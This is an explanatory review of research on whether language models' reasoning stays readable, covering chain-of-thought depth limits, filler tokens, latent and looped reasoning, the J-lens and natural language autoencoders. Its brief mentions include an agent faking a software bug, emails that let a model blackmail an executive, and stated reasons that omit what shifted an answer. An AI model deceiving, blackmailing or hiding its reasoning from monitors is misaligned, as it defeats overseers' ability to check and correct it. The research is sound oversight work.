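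Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks that are hard to do in parallel. A chain of thought greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers. One task was to square a number, take the remainder after a division, and repeat. Unlike the shuffles, these squarings have no known general shortcut through pairing, so they have to be done one after another.

Many tasks that people would write out as a long chain of steps are closer to the shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a transformer can track the cups, and can work out whether a route connects two points on a map, if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A long written solution is therefore poor evidence that the model needed to write out the steps.

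### Why long reasoning should show up in text

These theorems support an argument for reading a model's chain of thought. One pass through the layers allows a limited number of sequential steps, and the model can send a result from the last layer back to the first only by writing a token. A longer chain of steps must therefore leave intermediate results in the text, where people can read them.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this using opaque serial depth, which they define as the longest sequence of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a model can do between one readable point and the next. Operations done in parallel count as one step. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps, for example, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so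 on.

For Gemma 3 27B, the largest model they calculated by hand, the depth is at most:

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, the limit is 11,662 steps. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, whereas writing one more token allows up to another 11,662.

The argument is sound within its limits, but 11,662 elementary operations are enough for some reasoning, as the Dallas example shows in a much smaller model than today's best. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas a real model only has to handle the inputs it receives. It may have memorized some answers or use a shortcut that works for short inputs.

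A larger problem is that steps that must pass through tokens may still be unreadable to people. The tokens in the proofs encode a machine's tape, and the mathematics does not require them to have their English meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead base their confidence on the fact that models learn to write by imitating people, so their words should mostly keep their usual meanings. The researchers expect this reason to weaken if companies greatly expand the later training that rewards a chain of thought for leading to correct answers.

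They also point out that a readable token is a snapshot of the computation and may not explain it. If a model writes the order of the cups after every shuffle, a reader learns each result but not how the network worked it out within each pass. The text might still be enough to predict the final answer and how that answer would change if someone altered an intermediate line.

### Rows of dots

Text written before an answer can help a model even when the text is meaningless. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in a form of clock arithmetic. The model couldn't solve hard cases when it had to answer at once, but it could when a row of dots came before the answer.

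The dots contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to compute new activations. A list of 12 items contains 220 possible trios, and the network can check different trios at different positions in parallel. The dots therefore add width but not depth, because each dot is the same whatever the top layer computed and so can't carry its results back to the bottom layer. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers with a polynomial number of such padding tokens stay within TC⁰.

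The small model learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions in which the steps could be done in parallel. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found no benefit from filler text in one of the company's models, but more recent models do benefit. In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when filler such as a row of counting numbers came before the answer.

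Here the visible text has nothing to do with the reasons for the answer. A sentence could still describe the small model's task, which is to check the trios and report whether any works.

### Feeding an activation back in

Hao and colleagues went further in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) with a method they call Coconut. The model feeds its last activation straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. They call each of these activations a continuous thought. They started with GPT-2 trained on written solutions, then trained it with the first written step replaced by continuous thoughts, then the first two, and so on.

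One of their tests, ProsQA, uses invented categories. The prompt lists facts such as "every lempus is a rorpus", says which category Alex belongs to, and asks which of two other categories Alex belongs to. Answering requires finding the right chain of facts among many dead ends. The other test discussed here, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems.

| Method | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
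| Immediate answer | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Written steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Continuous thoughts | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Fixed placeholders, same gradual training | 96.6% | 24.1% |

Hao and colleagues examined what the model was doing on ProsQA by making it switch back to words after one or two continuous thoughts and looking at the probabilities of the categories it might name next. The probability was spread over several possible next links after one thought and was more concentrated after two. They read this as something like breadth-first search, which explores all routes one link at a time instead of following a single route to its end.

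Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B and C, from B to D and E, from C to F, and from F to G. Another road leads from X to Z. The question is whether a driver starting at A can reach G or Z.

| Step | One written path | Places held together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A, B, C |
| 2 | D, a dead end | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | back to B, then E, a dead end | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |
| 4 | back to A, then C | |
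| 5 | F | |
| 6 | G | |

A writer who happened to try C first would need only three steps, but the method in the right-hand column always takes three because it involves no choices.

One activation can represent all these places if each has its own direction, at right angles to the others. The activation is an equal mixture of the directions for the places reached so far. If its length is 1, then when three places have been reached, the component along each direction is 1/√3, or about 0.58. After the third step, seven places have been reached, and each component is about 0.38. The activation has a component of about 0.38 along G and 0 along Z, so the answer is G.

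Zhu, Hao and colleagues proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) that a transformer with only two layers can search like this. The first layer gathers the start and end of each road into one position. The second layer attends from the current mixture to every road that starts at a place in the mixture, and adds the places where those roads end. The number of steps needed is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between any two places on the map. When a transformer with a fixed number of layers writes out its steps, the best method the researchers knew of needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of places, though a faster written method may exist.

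Words can describe each step of this search: from A, it reaches B and C; from those, D, E and F; and from those, G. The list gets long on a big map, but one short rule covers every step: add every place that a single road leads to from the places already reached. A reader who has the rule and the map can predict the answer, and also that closing the road from C to F would put G out of reach.

It is less clear that Coconut reasons this way. The last row of the results table comes from a control in which the researchers kept the gradual training but replaced the fed-back activations with fixed placeholders. The control scored almost as well on ProsQA, so most of the gain there seems to have come from the gradual training. The routes are only a few links long, and GPT-2's 12 layers may be enough to follow them in one pass. On the maths problems, feeding the activations back did help, but written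 steps helped more.

Reading probabilities also doesn't show what caused the answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that altering Coconut's continuous thoughts had little effect on its answers, and that the model relied on shortcuts in the data. If so, the thoughts mostly accompanied the answers rather than causing them. And ordinary models don't explore several routes just because their input contains several. Wu and colleagues (2025) fed models weighted mixtures of candidate words and found that the models mostly followed the most heavily weighted word.

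### Running the same layers again

A model can also take more steps between words by reusing layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through one block of layers repeatedly before picking each token. It has two layers before the block, four in it and two after it. Thirty-two loops amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though the model stores only eight. Users can choose a different number of loops for harder problems.

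The paper says that this design can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, but it offers at most suggestive evidence that the model does so. The researchers plotted how activations moved from loop to loop. Many settled at a fixed point, but some, including those for certain numerals in maths problems, kept circling. The small addition networks also computed their sums with circular patterns, and people have explained those in detail, so a pattern that looks alien may still be explainable.

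In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used such looping, also called recurrent depth, in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited its use so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Looping allows more computation between one written token and the next, as extra layers would, but it doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its working.

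Feeding activations back in place of words makes a bigger difference. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculation, Gemma 3 27B could take up to about 1.2 million steps in a row without a word between them if it ran through 100 continuous thoughts. If a model could also save activations between conversations and work on them again later, the number of steps would have no fixed limit.

### Putting latent steps into words

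Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate these figures by assuming that nobody can read a continuous thought, but they leave open whether that is true. One simple way to try to read one is the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the table that normally produces the scores for the next token. The result shows which words the activation would favour if the model stopped there.

Hao and colleagues did something similar with a problem about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The first continuous thought decoded to "180" and "9". The weekly total of 540 metres is either 3 × 60 = 180 metres per session, times 3, or 3 × 3 = 9 sprints, times 60 metres. The thought apparently contained the first results of both methods. A written solution would normally use only one method, but a sentence can mention both results.

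Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with varying numbers of loops, so its final layers had to learn to turn the state into a word after few loops or many. A researcher can therefore stop after each loop and read the model's current best word. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu and colleagues used this method and the logit lens on the model while it did arithmetic. They found little sign of intermediate results appearing in sequence before the final one. The readings also changed sharply with the layer and the decoding method.

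That failure has at least two possible explanations. The model may not have been working in steps, or it may have represented the steps in a form that these tools can't read. More loops brought only small improvements on the maths problems, which fits the first explanation. Even successful decoding gives only a word or two per step, and researchers can't tell from "180" whether the model multiplied, remembered or guessed. To find out, they need an intervention like the swap of Texas for California.

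More powerful translators now exist for ordinary models. Anthropic's work on J-space measures how much of an activation corresponds to words the model is disposed to output.

### Activations as messages

If words lose much of what an activation holds, two models should work together better when they exchange activations instead of text. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li paused one model partway through its layers, combined its activation with one from another model, and then let the first model continue. The models performed up to 27% better this way than when they communicated in English, and used less than a quarter of the computation.

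Other comparisons show a smaller gap. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and colleagues trained a network to translate one model's stored attention data into a form another model could use. Accuracy was about 3 to 5% higher than when the first model sent text, and the answers came about twice as fast. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), models that shared their internal states wrote 71 to 84% fewer tokens than models that communicated in text and were up to 14.6% more accurate.

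So text loses something useful, or at least the sending models fail to write it. But an activation takes up thousands of times as many bits as a token, and accuracy improves by a far smaller factor. Much of the benefit was speed, and for these tasks most of what the second model needed could apparently be put into words.

The second model's answer is harder to explain, however, because the conversation leaves no transcript. Someone would have to alter the message and rerun the model to find out which parts mattered.

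### What models now do without writing

The experiments with dots, continuous thoughts and loops mostly used small research models, but the most capable models are now also doing more without written steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that with reasoning switched off, Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks require an immediate numerical answer, so the model cannot hide its working in the reply. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought (the length of task it can manage, measured by how long people take) may have grown about tenfold.

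Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, also solves much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models did.

When Astra does write out its reasoning, the text is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested this by having a second model read the chain of thought and answer questions about it, such as which steps Astra had used to solve a maths problem or whether a planted hint had influenced the answer. The second model did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of text. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to "shorter, less informative CoTs", some of them empty or nearly so, and says that Astra seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models' chains were equally long. The gap remained on two others, including one in which a patient's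 opinion shifted Astra's answers without appearing in its stated reasons.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the growth in what models can do without writing out their reasoning to better pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He compares studying such models to neuroscience. Researchers can find small mechanisms in them, but the system's overall action "evades a description we can fully understand".

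A model can get better at solving problems without writing out steps, even if its chains of hidden steps don't get longer. The automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues built gave a depth of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B but only 4,096 for a larger design, which has 91 billion parameters and uses only some of the network for each token. A model can improve by storing more results that it once had to compute, or by checking more possibilities in parallel, as with the trios. A reader could follow the rule in such cases, although a full list of everything the model checked might be too long to read.

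## How much of a model's internal state it can put into words

A model that works out "Texas" without writing it may still hold the word in a form it could write if asked. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates how much of a model's activations is in this form. The title refers to a theory of the brain in which many separate processes share information through a small common store, and people can report only what is in the store. The researchers looked for a similar store in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They take no position on whether a model has experiences.

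### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works badly in earlier layers because later layers change how the model represents things. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for those changes.

To build it, the researchers calculated what would happen if someone slightly changed each number in an activation. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the last layer's numbers, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian. It differs from text to text, so they averaged it over 1,000 texts:

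J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all texts and all positions with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Each entry in the table gives the change in one of the last layer's numbers per unit change in one number at layer ℓ. To read an activation h, one multiplies it by the table and then continues as the model does after its last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

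The "norm" step rescales the result to a standard size, the table W_U gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are the ones this activation would make the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across many texts.

The lens averages over many texts because a concept can have an unusual effect in a particular prompt. In the prompt about the legs of a web-spinning animal, a stronger internal representation of "spider" makes "8" more likely. Across many texts, it mostly makes "spider" more likely, so the lens shows "spider". An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output, and on such prompts it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate step.

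In one test, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. The copied sentence included nothing about the calculation.

### Splitting an activation in two

The J-lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction in the activations. Because there are more tokens than numbers in an activation, some mixture of these directions can match almost any activation exactly, so a match alone would prove nothing. The researchers therefore allowed only a few directions at once, usually no more than 25, and no negative amounts:

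h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₂₅v₂₅ + r, with every a ≥ 0

They looked for the directions and amounts that bring the sum closest to h. That sum is the J-space part of the activation, and r is the remainder. The J-space consists of all activations that such a sum can match exactly.

They added directions until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would, which typically took about 25 directions in the layers between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the model. Earlier layers gave mostly noise, and the last few mainly showed the next token. The 25 directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

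Twenty-five directions don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were among the lens's top 25 tokens across all the middle layers at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When all 80 words on the list came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after Claude had read only the first few words. Claude seems to have represented the category by activating the directions for many of its members.

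### Which part changes the answer

The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, and it named soccer. They then measured how much of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions the activation contained. When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, Claude named rugby instead.

This result follows partly from the method, because the J-lens selects directions that make the model write particular words. For a fairer test, the researchers found a representation of each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded Claude's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and repeated the swap with each.

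A similar test used 90 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. This time, the researchers represented each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it through different clues.

| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
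| Same, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For naming, a swap succeeded if it brought the new item into the model's top five answers. For the two-step questions, the matching new answer had to come first.

The remainder affects the answer mostly through the J-space, the part of the internal state that the model can put into words. After the researchers changed the remainder, later layers could derive the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by keeping the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the success rate on two-step questions fell from 28% to 6% (last row of the table). The remainder is still a cause of the answer by Woodward's test.

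The 59% and 5% come from changes that the researchers scaled to the same size. Without this scaling, the J-space part would have been only about a quarter as long as the remainder, because length is proportional to the square root of variance. The comparison shows that a change in a J-space direction affects the report far more than an equally large change elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size.

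*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic had invited, considers another explanation for the two-step results. A model's representation of "Paris" might be close to "France" plus "capital city", so that swapping France for another country would change the answer directly. The evidence against this is that swapping the intermediate concept works at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The review finds this convincing for Claude, but notes that the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

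In a separate experiment, researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical principles relevant to the task. They then tested it without asking for reflection. In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had faked a software bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words connected with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. Training the model's reflections therefore also changed its behaviour when it wasn't asked to reflect, and most of the change in this test depended on those directions. In a second test, about deceptive instructions, removing directions for such words undid only part of the improvement.

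### Why a small share of the variance can matter

In the invented Dallas example, a single number that accounted for 0.02% of the variance determined the answer. Something similar can happen in a real model if later layers multiply small differences by large weights.

The researchers found that, in the middle of the model, the next feed-forward layer amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. As a simplified example, suppose the J-space part of an activation has 7 units of variance and the rest has 93. If a layer multiplies the J-space part by ten and leaves the rest unchanged, the variances become 700 and 93, because variance grows with the square of the multiplier. The J-space part then accounts for 88% of the total. In real layers, the response to one direction also depends on the rest of the activation.

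A description of the activation could therefore explain more than 90% of the variance while omitting the part that determines what the model reports. But other outputs do depend on the rest of the activation.

### What a model does without the J-space

When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write, Claude still wrote fluently. Its scores hardly changed on answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, or finding an answer in a passage. Removing the directions over the widest range of layers brought its accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Claude also did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries and sonnets.

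Claude's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The written text apparently stored some of the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

A more targeted experiment used passages in Spanish and other languages. The researchers swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

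The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks. When Claude continued the passage, changing the word made no difference to the language of the continuation, so the word did not cause Claude to write in Spanish. Someone who saw only the J-lens might reasonably conclude that Claude wrote Spanish because its internal state contained the concept "Spanish". The J-lens can suggest a reason, but an intervention is still necessary to check it.

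The researchers call tasks that don't depend on the J-space "automatic" and contrast them with flexible tasks, in which the model has to use a piece of information in whatever way the prompt requires. They accept that this distinction is partly a matter of definition. For many practical tasks, nobody can yet predict whether the J-space will matter.

### Where to break a line

Many texts in a model's training data have lines of limited width, and models learn to start a new line in about the right place. To do this, they need some record of how many characters the line already has. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude short passages of this kind, with three different tasks. They also repeated each task after swapping every J-lens number in the forties for one in the sixties. These are the results for one passage:

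| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | line breaks at about the right width | no change |
| Give the line's length | at 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that length | at more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The results were similar across 11 passages. To give the letter, Claude had to use the number without writing it, and changing the number changed the letter. When Claude only had to continue the text, no number appeared.

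The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because with no numbers in the J-space there was hardly anything to swap. The absence of numbers is more informative, but the lens could have missed a count that the model stored in another form.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, had already found such a form in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the model has to compute that it won't fit in the remaining eight.

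Several attention heads in the first layer make a rough count of the characters in the line so far by estimating the number of tokens, multiplying by about four characters per token, and adjusting for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the count.

The model stores the result as a point on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. In those dimensions, the counts lie in order along a twisting curve, like the marks on a coiled tape measure. This curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep 150 counts clearly apart, and a separate dimension for each count, which would use too many dimensions.

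A second curve represents the width of earlier lines. Attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that a count matches a slightly larger width, making the match strong when the line is nearly full. A single head couldn't tell five remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several with different offsets. Near its last layer, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple dividing line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

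To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" example with the average activation for other counts. Replacing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting those dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports a related result for a small transformer that learned to break lines. Deleting the dimensions that hold the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve formed.

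The model started a new line because the current one had room for eight more characters and the next word needed ten. That sentence faithfully explains the line break, although the model apparently doesn't hold the character count as a word when it breaks the line. The count resembles Stich's subdoxastic states, and researchers could describe it from outside the model.

It helped that Gurnee and colleagues already knew what they were looking for. Characters are easy to count, so they could sort activations by the correct count and see the curve. They warn that this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to measure. They also did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit.

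The 10% figure describes what the J-space contains at one moment, not a limit on everything a model could report if people asked the right questions. In the line-breaking experiments, a question about the length brought a number into the J-space that wasn't there before. But an accurate report may use a different representation from the one that caused the behaviour. Claude's line break seems to have happened without a number in the J-space, although its answer "46" depended on one.

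### Adding 36 and 59

Reporting a method seems to be harder for a model than reporting a number. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other is exact but handles only the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a total ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

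When asked, the model produced an explanation that used the schoolbook method, which carries a 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, but the researchers found no sign of a carried 1 in the paths they traced.

Both accounts give 95 for 36 + 59 and 94 for 36 + 58, so checking sums can't tell them apart. They differ about what would happen after a change inside the model. Under the traced account, if the rough path were disabled, the answer would probably still end in 5 but might have the wrong first digit. The schoolbook account includes no rough total to disable. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learns to do addition separately.

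The J-lens can show some of the intermediate results in longer calculations. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 when given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7". In the lens's output, 21 rose to the top first, then 42 at a later layer, and finally 49. But the lens doesn't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* says more generally that the J-lens finds the variables a model uses but reveals little about the procedures that compute them. A model might therefore report the 21 correctly but make up how it was calculated.

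Even the variables are less clear for numbers than for other concepts. In a test of simple facts, swapping the model's representation of one country for another gave the matching new answer in 42 of 48 trials. Swapping small numbers the same way in questions about numbers gave it in none of 48 trials at normal strength. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the directions for number words.

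### What the lens misses

The J-lens has a direction for each token, so it can't directly show a concept whose name takes several tokens. When Claude read emails that would have let it blackmail an executive, the lens showed only "black". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a partial solution called the template lens, which finds a direction for a whole word from passages in which that word would come next. The researchers used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven inside the model, which then answered "German" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. But someone has to choose the words in advance, and the researchers used about 12,700.

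The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. If it listed "dog", "man" and "bite", a reader couldn't tell who bit whom. The model may well represent such relations, and an explanation often depends on them. An experimental "oracle lens" produces short phrases instead of single words. On the blackmail emails, one was "expose his affair and", which comes closer to a reason than "black" does. But the oracle lens needs two additional trained models, and it explained only 31% of the variance in a rescaled version of the activations.

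Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether these contain noise or concepts they don't recognise. They also don't know whether the first third of the model contains nothing it could put into words, or whether the lens can't read those layers.

The lens's results also depend on the vocabulary. The reviewer and two colleagues built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" often appeared after ambiguous sentences, such as a line that could be prose or part of a song. When they pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model got worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. This preliminary result suggests that a lens limited to English tokens could miss a step like this.

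The J-lens may not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The replication used 30 texts and later 150, while Anthropic used 1,000. The smaller number of texts probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Anthropic found that even ten were enough to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 is also a much smaller and older model, and nobody yet knows how large a model has to be before it develops a J-space like Claude's.

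Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) presented an improved version called the J++ lens. The original lens gives every position in its sample texts the same weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight each should get. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also calculates the effects of small changes differently, which gives cleaner results in early layers, and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason.

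In tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did, so some of what looked like missing words was a fault of the original lens. But the J++ lens still produces a ranked list of single tokens, which doesn't show how the concepts fit together. Natural language autoencoders are meant to show these connections by translating an activation into whole sentences.

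## What survives when an activation is translated into English

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a smaller code and then reconstruct the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a few short passages of English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how they built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

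### From activation to text and back

An NLA is a pair of models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The reconstructor never receives the original, so anything it recovers about a particular activation must come from the text.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, and the researchers insert the activation in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer then generates four or five short passages, which the reconstructor receives inside a second fixed prompt. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the original activation came from. A learned adjustment turns the reconstructor's own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

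Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation rescaled to length 1, ĥ is its reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation. Suppose the average squared distance from h is 0.40 to h̄ and 0.12 to ĥ. The FVE is then 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.70. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0.

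Plain copies of the model can't do this. They have never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be thinking about" at each cut. One text about Korean history stopped at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty was incomplete and that the text was a formal chronicle. The verbalizer learned to produce such summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. An NLA is therefore first trained on one model's guesses about what another model is computing.

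After the warm start, the two models train together without summaries. The reconstructor learns from its errors by gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because its output is a series of discrete word choices and gradients can't pass through them. In the NLAs for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to closer reconstructions more likely.

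This reward doesn't require readable English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty. Šekrst and Geld explain that it grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable, so its fluency is not evidence that it is accurate.

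The verbalizer could also do well by copying the prompt, since the prompt determines the activation. NLA texts sometimes quote a sentence from the prompt. But they are limited to about 500 tokens, and the researchers trained on activations from longer texts, so the verbalizer had to choose what to include.

### How much comes back

The FVE of the Claude NLAs rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 during training, and each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount. The FVE of an NLA for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training on 16 high-end chips.

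Two models that train together might develop a private code, in which word order or the choice of synonyms carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering the text before the reconstructor read it. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the meaning of the text. Cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, as did a rewrite that removed contradictions. The second result suggests that the verbalizer does better by covering several incompatible guesses than by settling on one.

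An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 from at most 500 tokens is higher than the earlier rate–distortion estimate for a page of ordinary prose. That estimate treated an activation's numbers as independent. Real activations must have more structure than that, unless NLA texts carry much more information per token than ordinary prose.

The other 20 to 40% of the variance may include the exact wording of earlier text, precise quantities like the number of characters in a line, distinctions that have no name, or variation that later layers ignore. As with the J-space, a small share of the variance could be decisive, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that the text contains 70% of the model's reasons.

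The shortfall also doesn't show that the rest can't be put into words. The FVE was still rising with more training, and a longer text might have included more. The reconstructor may fail to use information that the text states correctly. The FVE is an average, so the text for a particular activation may be much better or worse than the figure suggests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests of whether NLA texts revealed things that an activation ought to contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. The texts improved on all five as the FVE rose, though sometimes only a little. On one text-classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ too much for a clean comparison, but the result is a reason not to rank NLAs by FVE alone.

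### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A description can match an activation without identifying what caused the output. To find out whether NLA texts identify causes, the researchers edited them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA text for the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit several times. That alone is weak evidence that the model had planned the rhyme, because another language model could have guessed "rabbit" from the carrot and "grab it".

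The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

AR stands for the activation reconstructor. They then added this difference to the model's real activation h at the end of the line, with its size set by a number α:

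new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Using the difference cancels out any error the NLA makes in the same way in both versions, and it keeps the unexplained part of the activation in place.

When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". At this strength, the added vector is at least half as long as the activation, which is a large change.

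A stricter test is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This had no effect on the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The failure on Opus may therefore be due to the choice of layer, a plan spread over several positions, or a reconstruction that is too rough.

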